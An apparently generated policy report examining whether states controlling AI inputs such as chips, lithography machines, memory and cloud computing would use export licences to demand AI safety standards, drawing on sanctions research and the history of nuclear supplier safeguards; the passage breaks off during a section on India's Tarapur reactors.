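# Chokepoints and AI safety: would states that control AI's inputs demand safety standards or block them?

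## Which inputs AI depends on, and who controls them

In trade policy, a chokepoint is an input that many buyers need, few suppliers control and nobody can quickly replace. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depends on several. Companies train and run large AI models on specialised chips. A handful of factories make these chips, and they need printing machines that only one company sells, a scarce type of memory, and minerals that come mostly from China. The chips use a great deal of electricity, and many AI developers rent them from cloud companies instead of buying them. A state with authority over one of these inputs has leverage, meaning it can change another party's conduct by threatening to withhold the input or offering to supply it.

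A state that can stop another from building advanced AI by cutting off its chips could make supply conditional on safety tests for every large model the buyer trains. It could just as well demand money, loyalty in foreign policy, or the repeal of the buyer's own AI safety rules. Many proposals for governing AI rely on demands for safety measures, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sets out the practical reasons they focus on computing hardware. Outsiders can detect large training runs because these need big buildings and a lot of power. Governments can exclude buyers from advanced chips. The number of operations used to train a model can be counted, and it gives a rough measure of what the model can do. These properties would be equally useful to a state that wanted fees or the repeal of another country's safety law.

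### The inputs and their holders

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates the world's stock of AI chips from company accounts and analysts' reports. Figures for chip factories come from TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), and those for memory come from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026).

| Input | Main holder | Share |
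| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip design | Nvidia (United States) | Over 60% of AI computing power, early 2026 |
| Chip fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | 72.5% of contract chipmaking revenue, second quarter of 2026 |
| Lithography machines for the most advanced chips | ASML (Netherlands) | All of them |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | 50% and 33%, second quarter of 2026 |
| Rare earths and gallium | China | About 90% of rare-earth refining and nearly all primary gallium, mid-2020s |
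| Electricity | No single holder | Most countries generate most of their own |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle (United States) | 71% of AI computing power, end of 2025 |

Estimates of how long it would take to replace these inputs are much less certain than estimates of market share. China is the only large buyer that has had to try replacing several of them at once, and its effort is still under way.

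Google and Amazon design most of the AI chips that Nvidia does not. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, shipments of Google's chip, the TPU, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s (an older Nvidia chip that Epoch uses as a unit). That quarter's shipments equal about half of all the TPU capacity that existed at the end of 2025. So a buyer could perhaps switch from Nvidia in a year or two, but would still be buying American-designed chips.

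Chinese chips are the alternative outside American control. Chinese firms supplied nearly 41% of the AI accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025, against Nvidia's 55%, according to market research summarised in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. Counting cards probably understates the shift, because Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier, has already passed Nvidia as China's main source of rated computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch attributes this to a pause in Nvidia's official exports. The difference in chip power also matters. On Epoch's numbers, the H20, the weaker chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, rates at about 15% of an H100, while Huawei's Ascend 910B rates at about 35%. But Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of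 2025, excluding smuggled chips and chips they rent abroad, and that share had been falling.

Fabrication explains much of the difference. TSMC makes chips to other companies' designs, and its revenue share includes phone chips and older products. Samsung and Intel both released products made with the newest manufacturing generation, labelled 2 nanometres, in early 2026, months before TSMC's first was due, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). These rivals have the skill but lack volume, and TSMC's own lines for AI processors are full. TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production there only around the end of 2024, so three to five years is a fair guess for shifting a meaningful part of the supply. SMIC, the leading Chinese manufacturer, raised its revenue by 20% in one quarter of 2026 and now nearly matches Samsung's 5.9% share,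 but TrendForce attributes that growth to consumer electronics and to the minor chips that surround AI processors.

SMIC also lacks the best lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. ASML is the only company that supplies them, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, and the Dutch government has not let ASML sell them to China. ASML needed about two decades to get from early research to machines that factories could run all day. A well-funded follower that knows the technology works should be quicker, but EUV machines would still take longer to replace than any other input on the list.

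High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data quickly. Counterpoint's figures include only three companies: SK Hynix with 50% of the market, Samsung with 33%, and the American firm Micron with 18%. Their shares change quickly. A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung had 15%. A newcomer takes much longer to gain share. The Chinese memory maker CXMT raised its share of the whole market for DRAM, the standard type of working memory, from 4% to 10% over the same year, but it still does not appear in the high-bandwidth figures.

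AI depends on rare earths and gallium indirectly, since its processors are mostly silicon. Rare earths go into the strong magnets inside motors and precision machinery, including chipmaking tools, and gallium goes into power electronics and radio chips. Geology is not the main obstacle to replacing Chinese supply. Many countries turn bauxite into alumina, which yields gallium as a by-product, but several producers outside China stopped extracting it because they could not match Chinese prices. Restarting would take a few years and government funding. The capacity to separate the heavier rare earths is harder to rebuild.

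Electricity does not fit the definition of a chokepoint, at least between states, because few countries depend on a foreign supplier for it on the scale AI needs. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre typically needs about twice the rated power of its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. A million H100s would therefore need around 1.4 gigawatts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. The shortage is in domestic power plants and grid connections, which take years to build. A country with spare power can more easily use it to attract data centres than to threaten other countries.

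The five American companies' share of AI computing power rose from 63% at the start of 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Meta keeps its chips for itself, and the other four rent theirs out. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, get almost all of their computing power from cloud companies. In the broader cloud market, which includes ordinary business computing, Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67% of spending in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. Changes in market position have been among American firms. In the third quarter, Google's share was three points higher than a year earlier, Amazon's was three points lower, and the new names in the top ten were Anthropic and SpaceX, as Haranas (2026) reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3*. A customer can change providers in months if another has room, but building an equivalent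 at home takes years and needs all the other inputs. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, estimate that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind the most advanced AI systems.

Leverage from cloud services also lasts longer than leverage from chips. Once a chip has left the country, neither the exporter nor the US government can reliably tell who has it, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) from CNAS, another Washington think tank. A threat to withhold chips therefore applies mostly to future shipments, whereas a cloud company can close an existing customer's account the same day.

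### How an export licence works

A government that wants to use an input as leverage usually does so through export licences, which give permission to send controlled items abroad and can carry conditions. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls on civilian goods and on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

The process starts with a control list, in which BIS gives each sensitive product a code and defines it by technical thresholds. The codes for advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them are 3A090 and 4A090. The code and the destination together determine whether the exporter needs a licence. Even goods that are not on the list can require a licence because of their buyer or purpose. The buyer can trigger the requirement if BIS has put it on the Entity List, a register of organisations that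 the government considers a threat to US security or foreign policy. As an example of a restricted purpose, BIS began in October 2022 to require licences for goods headed for advanced chip production in China.

The exporter, not the foreign buyer, applies to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a licence. The application describes the goods, their quantity and purpose, the buyer and the final user. BIS consults other departments, chiefly Defense, State and Energy, then grants the licence, refuses it or returns the application. Under its published rules, BIS presumes that it will refuse licences for some destinations and decides case by case for others. It can attach terms to a licence, such as a ban on resale, regular reports or visits by inspectors. The exporter has to pass these terms on to the buyer and faces penalties for breaking them. The buyer may be beyond the reach of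 American courts, but it has a reason to comply because it will probably want another shipment.

The foreign direct product rule extends US export licensing to goods made abroad, including chips made in Taiwan with Korean memory. It applies if the goods are the direct product of US technology or software, or were made with equipment that is itself such a product, and BIS has brought that type of good or that buyer within the rule. For example, if a Chinese firm designs a chip and orders it from TSMC, and the rule covers the chip or the firm, TSMC needs a US licence to deliver it because its factories use American machines, even though no part of the deal takes place in the US. BIS used the rule in this way in 2020 to stop TSMC from producing for Huawei.

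BIS has widened the rule several times since. In December 2024 it extended the rule to foreign chipmaking equipment containing any amount of US-origin circuitry, and it counted any chip made with American machines as US-origin. CSIS reads that definition as covering effectively every chip in the world. BIS exempted equipment from the Netherlands, Japan and some other countries, so the rule covers less in practice than its wording suggests. Still, because of the rule, the state with final control over an input may not be the one where it is made. Washington can restrict much of what TSMC and the Korean memory makers sell.

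American allies have no equivalent to the United States' power over goods made abroad. They can require licences for goods that leave their own territory, as the Netherlands and Japan have done for chipmaking machines. The international export-control lists that most of them follow change slowly, because every member country, including Russia, must agree to a new entry, which can take three years. China has given itself powers much closer to the American ones, including power over goods made abroad.

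### Four kinds of condition

A supplier can attach terms for very different purposes. For example, if a data-centre company in Norland, an invented country, wanted 50,000 advanced American chips, BIS would have to decide what terms to set.

- A safety condition is a term about how an AI system is built, tested, safeguarded or run, so that it does not cause harm. BIS might require that independent testers check any large model trained on the chips for help with making biological weapons, and that the company hold back a model that fails.
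- A security condition keeps goods, computing power or model weights away from rivals or thieves. (Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever holds them can run it.) BIS might require the company to keep the chips in one guarded building and refuse Chinese customers.
- A commercial condition brings the supplier money, investment or market share. Norland's sovereign wealth fund might have to put $5 billion into American data centres.
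- A political condition is about the buyer's laws, alliances or foreign policy and has nothing to do with how it uses the chips. Norland's parliament might have to repeal a law that makes American AI companies test their models before release.

One licence could contain all four kinds of condition. Safety and security conditions are the easiest to confuse, because protecting a model from theft does make the world somewhat safer if the model could do harm. But a company could fully meet a security condition and still train a dangerous model and release it untested. Officials often describe security conditions as making AI "safe" or "trusted", so the wording of a condition is a better guide to what it requires than the speech announcing it. The political example also shows why a state's ability to impose conditions is little evidence by itself that it will help AI safety, since it could offer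 Norland the same chips in return for running safety tests or for ending them.

All four are forms of conditional access, which means supplying an input only if the buyer meets stated terms. Denial means refusing supply whatever the buyer does. The October 2022 controls, which banned sales of the best AI chips to anyone operating in China, were denial. A Chinese laboratory with careful safety testing got the same refusal as one with none, so the controls gave laboratories no reason to start testing. Part of the explanation is that terms are of little use if nobody can check them. CNAS argues that BIS applies blanket controls because it cannot see where chips go or what people do with them. In October 2023 BIS asked for ideas about exempting chips with built-in limits on training large, dangerous models. CNAS wanted to build on that with conditional licensing, under which chips with approved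 security features would be exempt from new restrictions.

Denial also loses its effect faster than conditional access does. It pushes foreign firms to remove American parts from their products, and each firm that succeeds leaves the United States with less to withhold. Harsh conditions have some of the same effect, and in practice the two approaches are hard to separate, since a ban with published terms for lifting it is a form of conditional access and a licence whose terms no buyer could meet is effectively a refusal.

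Finding out whether control of an input has ever served safety, in AI or in older industries, therefore requires answering four questions about each case. The first is who held the input, which shows whether there was a real chokepoint or whether the buyer could have gone elsewhere. The second is what the holder demanded, which shows which of the four kinds of condition it was. The third is whether the holder made the demand a written condition of supply, since many demands turn out to be hopes that ministers expressed in the same week as a sale. The fourth, and the hardest to answer, is whether the other side complied because of the condition. Norland may test its models after buying the chips, but if its government had already planned to require the tests, the licence did not cause the testing.

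## When a threat to withhold an input wins a concession

Suppose the United States tells the government of Norland, the invented country that wanted 50,000 American chips, that it will stop the sale unless Norland makes its AI companies run safety tests. Norland has to compare two costs. If it refuses, it may lose the chips. Call that loss L, and call the chance that Washington carries out the threat p. If it agrees, its companies have to pay for the tests and launch products later, and some voters may resent taking orders from abroad. Call all of that C. Norland gives in when

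p × L > C

Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) put the comparison in words in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, the best-known collection of sanctions cases. They write that the target's costs of defiance must be greater than its perceived costs of compliance. "Perceived" matters because Norland acts on its own estimates of all three numbers, and Washington has to guess those estimates.

With L at $10 billion, p at 0.3 and C at $2 billion, refusing costs Norland $3 billion on average and agreeing costs $2 billion, so it agrees. It would agree at any p above 0.2. A government can therefore win a concession with a threat it probably would not carry out, provided the buyer would lose enough without the input.

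### Agreeing without complying

Norland could also pass a law requiring the tests and then let its companies skip them, which saves the $2 billion. Washington can punish this only if it finds out. If q is the chance that it does, Norland runs the tests in fact, and not only on paper, when

q × p × L > C

With q at 0.5, cheating costs Norland $1.5 billion on average, less than the $2 billion it saves, so it agrees and then cheats. To prevent this, Washington would need to catch more than two-thirds of violations.

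This puts safety conditions at a disadvantage against other demands. If Washington asks for an investment in American data centres, it can see whether the money arrives. If it asks Norland's parliament to repeal a law, the vote is public. In both cases q is close to 1. It is much harder to find out from abroad whether a company tested a model honestly before releasing it. A supplier with few inspectors will therefore get more real compliance from commercial and political demands than from equally burdensome safety demands.

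### What the threat costs the supplier

Carrying out a threat also costs the supplier money. Suppose stopping the sale would cost American firms $1 billion in profit, and Norland would respond with tariffs costing another $500 million. Washington gains from carrying out the threat only if it values Norland's concession at more than $1.5 billion. Norland can do the same calculation, and it bases its estimate of p largely on the result. If Norland has already refused and seems unlikely to change its mind, the main remaining reason to stop the sale is to make the next country take the next threat seriously.

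Governments that dislike the cost often impose weak sanctions. Hufbauer and colleagues describe how the Reagan administration tried in 1988 to force out Panama's ruler, Manuel Noriega, without permanently damaging the country's economy. It added sanctions step by step and then weakened them with exemptions. Noriega stayed in power until the United States used military force.

The supplier also has to convince the buyer that complying will keep the input coming. If Norland thinks there is a 15% chance of losing the chips even after it runs the tests, testing lowers its risk only from 30% to 15%. That reduction is worth $1.5 billion, and Norland refuses. Denial is the extreme case because complying gains the buyer nothing, however large L is.

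### Hubs, and the institutions to use them

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) examines why some states can make such threats and others cannot. It argues that worldwide networks for money, data and goods tend to concentrate on a few hubs, because each new user gains by joining the hub that others already use. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off from it, which the paper calls the chokepoint effect, and can watch what passes through it, which the paper calls the panopticon effect. In the terms used here, the chokepoint effect makes L large and the panopticon effect raises q.

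The evidence comes from two detailed case histories. SWIFT, a service based near Brussels that carries payment messages between banks, grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. When the United States and its allies agreed, they could both obtain information from SWIFT and shut other states out of it. American agencies also collected enormous amounts of foreign internet data from companies on US soil, but Washington had no legal institution that could make those companies cut other countries off. To coerce other countries, a state therefore needed both control of a hub and domestic institutions that could use it. Even with SWIFT on its territory, the European Union could not use it for coercion unless its member states agreed unanimously.

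The United States can withhold chips through export licensing. Farrell and Newman chose their two cases to show that this kind of coercion is plausible, so the cases cannot establish how often it wins concessions. Farrell and Newman also identify markets where it should fail, such as oil, which has too many sellers for anyone to have a single point of control.

### Substitutes, and why denial speeds them up

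L also falls over time as the buyer finds other suppliers or learns to make the input itself. If substitutes cut Norland's loss by 20% a year, L falls from $10 billion to $8 billion after one year and $6.4 billion after two. With p still at 0.3, the expected cost of refusing falls from $3 billion to $2.4 billion and then to $1.92 billion. After about 1.8 years it is less than the $2 billion cost of the tests, and Norland does better by abandoning the agreement, even if Washington would detect every violation. If substitutes cut the loss by only 5% a year, the agreement would last nearly eight years. So the time it takes to replace an input matters as much as a supplier's market share.

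A buyer can spend money to replace an input sooner, and an outright ban gives it a stronger reason to do so than a conditional threat does. Suppose Norland could spend $4 billion on a domestic alternative that would spare it 60% of the $10 billion it would lose from a cut-off. While the chance of a cut-off is 0.3, the alternative saves $1.8 billion on average and is not worth building. After a ban, it saves $6 billion, and Norland builds it. Under a threat, Norland would have even less reason to build it if it trusted that complying would protect its supply.

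Some past cases suggest that states look for alternatives when another state controls an input they need. Germany developed wireless telegraphy partly in response to Britain's hold on undersea cables before the First World War. Farrell and Newman write that Washington's decision to exclude ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, from global supply chains appears to have led Beijing to reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers. After the United States restricted foreign access to two leading American AI models in June 2026, Woodward and Rogoyski advised countries without such models to hedge with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and to build capability jointly with their neighbours.

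Even without a cut-off, threats can push states to look for substitutes. When Western governments talked of excluding Russia from SWIFT in 2014, President Putin responded that more and more countries were looking for ways to depend less on the dollar. So conditional access slows substitution but does not prevent it, especially if the supplier threatens often.

### What the supplier asks for

*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines the term as using a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. The definition doesn't specify what a state bargains for.

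A state can use the same threat to demand different things, but the concessions it can win are limited. Norland will concede up to $3 billion to keep its access to the chips. Suppose Washington wants Norland to run safety tests, which would cost Norland $2 billion, to invest in American data centres, at a net cost of $2.5 billion, and to repeal a law that burdens American AI companies, at a cost of $1.5 billion. Any two of these would cost more than $3 billion, so Washington can get only one. If it most fears a dangerous model built abroad, it will ask for the tests. If it cares most about the sales of American AI companies, it will ask for the repeal and have too little leverage left to get the tests. Norland depends on the chips equally in both cases, so predicting what Washington will demand requires knowing how highly it ranks safety.

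States have used economic threats against international rules. In the early 2000s the United States threatened members of the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and other mass atrocities, to make them sign treaties exempting Americans from prosecution. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) records 186 disputes unrelated to trade for 2000 to 2005, and 71 of them are these threats.

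A supplier's competing aims can also weaken a demand it has already made. In 1996 the United States passed a law to penalise foreign firms that invested in Iranian oil and gas, but it later waived the penalties for European firms, so Iran kept its access to Western money and oilfield technology. The US government evidently cared more about good relations with Europe than about pressure on Iran.

### Threats work best on friends

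Drezner (1999), in *The Sanctions Paradox*, had earlier explained how the relationship between the two sides affects the bargain. He assumes that a government considering a concession also thinks about its next dispute with the same opponent. Giving in to an enemy raises C, because it hands over something the enemy can use later and makes the government look easy to push around. A government expects few future disputes with a friend, so C is little more than the direct loss from the concession.

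The same expectation affects the side making the threat. A government will threaten a rival with sanctions even if its own losses would be nearly as large as the rival's, because it wants to deny the rival any gain. It threatens a friend only if the friend would lose far more. Governments therefore mostly threaten adversaries, who concede least, rather than friends, who concede most, which is the paradox of the title.

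Drezner (1998) opens *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* with two cases. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, United Nations sanctions cost it roughly half its pre-war national income, but it gave up no Kuwaiti territory until a military coalition drove it out. In 1991 and 1992, the United States withheld guarantees for $10 billion of loans to Israel, demanding that it stop building new settlements in the occupied territories. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir refused and lost the next election, and the new government agreed to the freeze. Israel lost far less than Iraq did, but conceding was also far less dangerous for it. Drezner reports that statistical tests strongly supported the model.

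In Hufbauer and colleagues' larger collection of cases, sanctions likewise succeeded at least partly in 46% of episodes between friendly countries, 33% between neutral ones and 19% between antagonists. In seven of the nine successes against antagonists, the sanctioning side also used or threatened military force. Friends also trade more with each other, which raises L, and if governments threaten friends only when they expect to win, the 46% partly reflects which disputes they choose. I still expect an American ally to accept a safety condition on chips much more readily than China would. An ally would also be more likely to give up its own safety law under pressure.

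### How often economic pressure works

Estimates of how often sanctions succeed vary widely, mainly because researchers count different things. Hufbauer and colleagues examined 174 sanctions cases from the First World War to 2000, split into 204 observations because some cases had several targets, aims or phases. They scored each observation from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning side got what it wanted and on how much the sanctions contributed, and counted it as a success if the two scores multiplied to 9 or more. By that standard, 34% succeeded overall, with a rate of 51% for modest demands, such as freeing a political prisoner, and around 30% for larger ones, such as changing a government. Restrictions on trade alone, the closest match to withholding chips, succeeded 25% of the time.

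*Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (Pape 1997) reviewed an earlier edition with 115 cases and accepted only 5 of its 40 successes. Of the other 35, Pape judged that force had settled 18, 8 showed no evidence that the target had conceded, 6 were not economic sanctions, and 3 were unclear. Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, defended the original count in the journal *International Security*, which also published *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* in the same exchange. The 2007 edition, with many more cases, still found a 34% success rate.

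Pape's figure is low partly because he asked only whether economic pressure without force can win major political concessions. He excluded disputes over trade terms, where he accepted that such pressure could be useful. He classes an American threat to China over human rights as a sanction, but the same threat over copyright as part of a trade war. A demand for AI safety tests could fall into either category. A country that sees AI as a commercial product might treat the demand like a product regulation, while one that sees AI as the basis of its military power would treat it as a matter of national security. Pape's reasons for pessimism apply in both cases. National pride stiffens resistance, governments organise substitutes, and rulers shift the economic costs onto people without influence.

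Both counts consist mostly of sanctions that governments imposed. A target that expects to give in has reason to do so before sanctions are imposed, so successes should cluster among threats. Morgan and colleagues therefore searched news archives for threats as well and found 1,412 cases, 567 of which never went beyond a threat. Nearly half of the 1,412 were trade disputes. The success rate depends heavily on how one defines success and how one counts the 388 cases whose outcome was unknown or still open.

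| What counts as success | All 1,412 cases | The 1,024 with a known outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The target gave in, wholly or partly | 27% | 38% |
| The same, plus negotiated settlements | 41% | 56% |
| The sanctioning side did better than the target | 32% | 44% |

CNAS's *When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best* (2019) puts the academic consensus on the success rate of sanctions at about 40%, which is within this range. Counting negotiated settlements as successes, 262 of the 567 cases that stopped at a threat succeeded (46%), compared with 37% of cases in which sanctions followed. On the strictest definition, countries acting together succeeded 51% of the time and countries acting alone 31%. This fits the bargaining logic, since a buyer has fewer alternatives when several suppliers cooperate. The evidence on what else helps is weaker, and Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues note in *Determinants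 of Sanctions Effectiveness* (2013) that earlier studies reached mixed findings on the factors behind success.

Even the threat data leave out the arrangement most relevant to AI, a standing condition that buyers routinely meet. Many laws threaten penalties against any country that, say, sponsors terrorism, and most countries never come near breaking them. Morgan and colleagues excluded these standing threats unless a country was violating the law, because counting all of them would have greatly exaggerated how well threats work. A licence with published terms works in much the same way, so buyers who keep to the terms never appear in the data. The success rates above therefore probably understate what a routine condition of supply can achieve, but they don't show by how much.

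## Supplier groups that made nuclear safeguards a condition of sale

Nuclear trade has the longest record of a standing condition of supply, which buyers meet routinely and which counts of threats and sanctions miss. Since 1992 most of the countries that sell reactors and nuclear fuel have agreed to sell only to states that accept safeguards, meaning inspections and records that show whether a country has diverted nuclear material to weapons. Safeguards do not prevent reactor accidents, so in this report they count as a security condition.

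Suppliers want this proof because the same technology can produce reactor fuel or material for bombs. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235, the type that splits easily, to below 5% for most power reactors and around 90% for weapons. Reprocessing plants extract plutonium from used fuel, and plutonium can go into new fuel or a bomb.

### From a list of goods to a condition on the whole country

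Canada gave India a research reactor, CIRUS, in the 1950s without requiring inspections, partly because the deal predated the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The United States supplied heavy water for the reactor. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from CIRUS and called the test peaceful.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, obliges its members to export nuclear material and specially designed equipment only under IAEA safeguards, but it doesn't list the equipment. According to the Zangger Committee's *History*, fifteen states met informally in Vienna between 1971 and 1974 to write the list, chaired by the Swiss professor Claude Zangger. The IAEA circulated it in September 1974. It became known as the trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers inspections. Buyers had to promise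 not to use the material for explosives, accept IAEA safeguards on it, and re-export it only to countries that accepted the same conditions.

These inspections covered only the imported goods and the material that passed through them. A buyer could run an imported reactor under inspection and a home-built one without inspection. The committee also had no control over France, a major exporter that had refused to join the treaty.

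After the Indian test, Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, invited Britain, the Soviet Union, West Germany, France, Canada and Japan to form what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) reconstructs the group's history from British archives. The members quickly settled most of the terms of sale. Buyers would have to guard the material against theft, promise not to use it for explosions, and get the supplier's consent before enriching uranium above 20% in a plant they had bought. The members could not agree on requiring full-scope safeguards, meaning international inspection of all of a country's nuclear material, not only what a supplier sold it.

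By September 1975 British officials counted four of the seven members in favour of full-scope safeguards and two more that would agree if France did. France refused because it would not tie its exports to a treaty it considered discriminatory and did not want a permanent institution policing nuclear sales. The British suggested a compromise under which any plant that handled inspected material would also become subject to inspection, but American officials expected the French to find that almost as unattractive. The guidelines that fifteen governments published in February 1978 required safeguards only on the goods sold.

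Congress went further that March with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which made full-scope safeguards a condition of American reactor and fuel exports to any state other than the five nuclear powers, after a transition of about two years. The president could waive the condition, but Congress could overrule the waiver.

The Suppliers Group then stopped meeting for more than thirteen years. Stewart blames French resistance and the Carter administration's turn to a separate study of reprocessing. Pakistan's agents took advantage of the gap to buy ordinary industrial parts in Europe that were not on the trigger list, including inverters, which control the speed of electric motors and also drive the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Britain knew of possible purchases as early as 1976. Because the group was not meeting, Britain asked the other manufacturing countries one at a time to stop selling,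 while its trade officials worried about lost exports. Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978.

Inspectors' discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War gave the suppliers a reason to start again. On 3 April 1992, in Warsaw, they adopted the condition that France had blocked. According to the IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992), members should not authorise trigger-list exports to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless that state has an agreement with the IAEA covering all its present and future peaceful nuclear activities. Members may still supply what they consider essential to the safe operation of existing plants, if inspectors cover those plants, and may honour contracts they had already signed. At the same meeting they agreed to control about 65 kinds of dual-use equipment, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *1992 Public statement Warsaw*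 (1992).

By then, members had to change fairly little to adopt the condition. The United States, Germany and most other members already required full-scope safeguards under their own policies, and France joined the NPT that August. Every member was now inside the treaty, so the condition did not affect their trade with each other. They agreed on a common policy eighteen years after the Indian test, and only after their national policies had nearly converged. The older Zangger Committee moved even more slowly. Thirteen years after Warsaw, the United Nations (2005) recorded that the committee was only discussing full-scope safeguards.

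### What inspectors check, and what follows a breach

A country that accepts full-scope safeguards declares all its nuclear material to the IAEA and describes the plants that hold it. Operators keep accounts of each batch, and the government sends the IAEA regular reports of what came in, what went out and what remains. Inspectors compare the reports with the plant's books, count and measure the material, and leave seals and cameras in place between visits. The IAEA designs the system to detect the loss of enough material for one bomb, which it sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

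Iraq, an NPT member, had accepted these inspections but ran its secret programme at sites it did not declare. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that lets inspectors take environmental samples, ask for access to undeclared sites, and visit places without nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops. Adopting a protocol remains voluntary, and 144 states have ratified one, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons.

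If inspectors find a breach, the IAEA's board can stop assistance, ask for the return of material, demand that the state correct the breach and report the case to the UN Security Council. The Council may impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. US law also requires Washington to secure the right to demand its goods back if a partner that is not a recognised nuclear-weapon state explodes a device or violates its IAEA agreement. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, notes in *Nuclear Suppliers Group* that the group cannot punish buyers or its own members. It adds that suppliers have refused few NPT members and that nearly all refusals concerned states with uninspected programmes. Buyers that accept the condition generally get the goods, so the condition differs from a refusal to sell.

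Safeguards come close to a safety standard in some respects. They govern what a buyer does inside its own plants, including plants the supplier had nothing to do with, and an outside agency checks compliance. A comparable AI condition would cover all the large models trained in a country, not only those trained on imported chips. However, nuclear inspectors measure a quantity of material and look for one forbidden use. They don't have to judge whether a reactor is well designed or its staff well trained. Governments dealt with those questions separately in the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, under which members review each other's reports and no one loses access to fuel for a poor review. The Warsaw agreement included safety only as a reason to supply a buyer that had not met the safeguards condition.

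### Did countries change course because of it?

The condition seems to have worked best around 1990, when Argentina, Brazil and South Africa all opened their programmes to inspection. South Africa had built six nuclear weapons. President F. W. de Klerk ordered them dismantled soon after taking office in 1989, and the country joined the NPT in July 1991. The United States had stopped fuelling its research reactor in the mid-1970s and held back fuel for its power station at Koeberg after the 1978 Act. But South Africa found other fuel in Europe and enriched its own uranium for the bombs. It gave up the weapons when Cuban troops were leaving neighbouring Angola, the Cold War was ending and its white government was preparing to negotiate an end to its monopoly on power. De Klerk wanted to end the country's isolation, of which the nuclear embargo was a small part.

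Argentina and Brazil had refused the NPT and built uninspected enrichment plants. The American condition probably made matters worse at first. Washington cut off enriched uranium for Argentina's research reactors, and partly in response Argentina built an enrichment plant, which it revealed in 1983. After civilian governments replaced the generals in both countries, the neighbours began visiting each other's nuclear sites, and in 1991 they set up a joint inspection agency. That December they accepted IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material. The group's condition cannot have caused this decision, because the Warsaw meeting came four months later. But Germany, which had sold reactors to both, had already adopted the condition on its own, and both governments wanted foreign technology and investment. Supplier pressure gave them another reason to finish a settlement that domestic politics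 had made possible.

Nicholas Miller, a political scientist, argues that such cases give the wrong impression because they leave out the main successes of sanctions. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), he examines sanctions since the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws cutting off American aid to countries that pursued sensitive nuclear technology. He finds that sanctions failed to stop weapons programmes already under way but deterred other countries from starting them. The deterred countries don't appear on lists of sanctions cases, which is the same gap described earlier in the data on economic threats.

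According to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University account of his research, nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did in the decades after. Miller found that the more a country depended on the United States, the more likely it was to abstain. South Korea and Taiwan abandoned their programmes. In 1976 South Korea cancelled the purchase of a French reprocessing plant after Washington threatened its reactor financing and the two countries' wider relationship. Pakistan, which depended less on the United States, lost American aid in 1979 but continued its programme. Washington restored the aid two years later because it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet troops in Afghanistan.

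The correlation is hard to interpret because countries that depend on the United States often have its military protection as well, which reduces their need for a bomb. South Korea and Taiwan are strong cases for Miller because they faced serious enemies and had already started weapons programs, but they mainly stood to lose that protection, and the loss of nuclear goods was a small part of the threat.

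Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, finds that countries with nuclear power are no more likely than others to seek weapons. Their civil plants attract monitoring that can expose a secret programme, and these countries have more to lose from sanctions. In the notation of the previous section, buying reactors raises both q, the chance of detection, and L, the loss from a cut-off. Chips might do the same for a buyer whose economy relied on them, if the supplier could see how the buyer used them. Miller (2019) adds that sanctions will stay effective only if relief promptly follows a deal, and suggests giving nuclear aims priority over other disputes with the same country.

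### India finds other suppliers

The Tarapur power station near Mumbai has two American reactors, which the United States agreed in 1963 to fuel for thirty years. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 made further fuel depend on full-scope safeguards, and India refused them because it would have had to open its weapons work to inspectors. President Carter sent one more shipment in 1980 after the Senate narrowly failed to block it.

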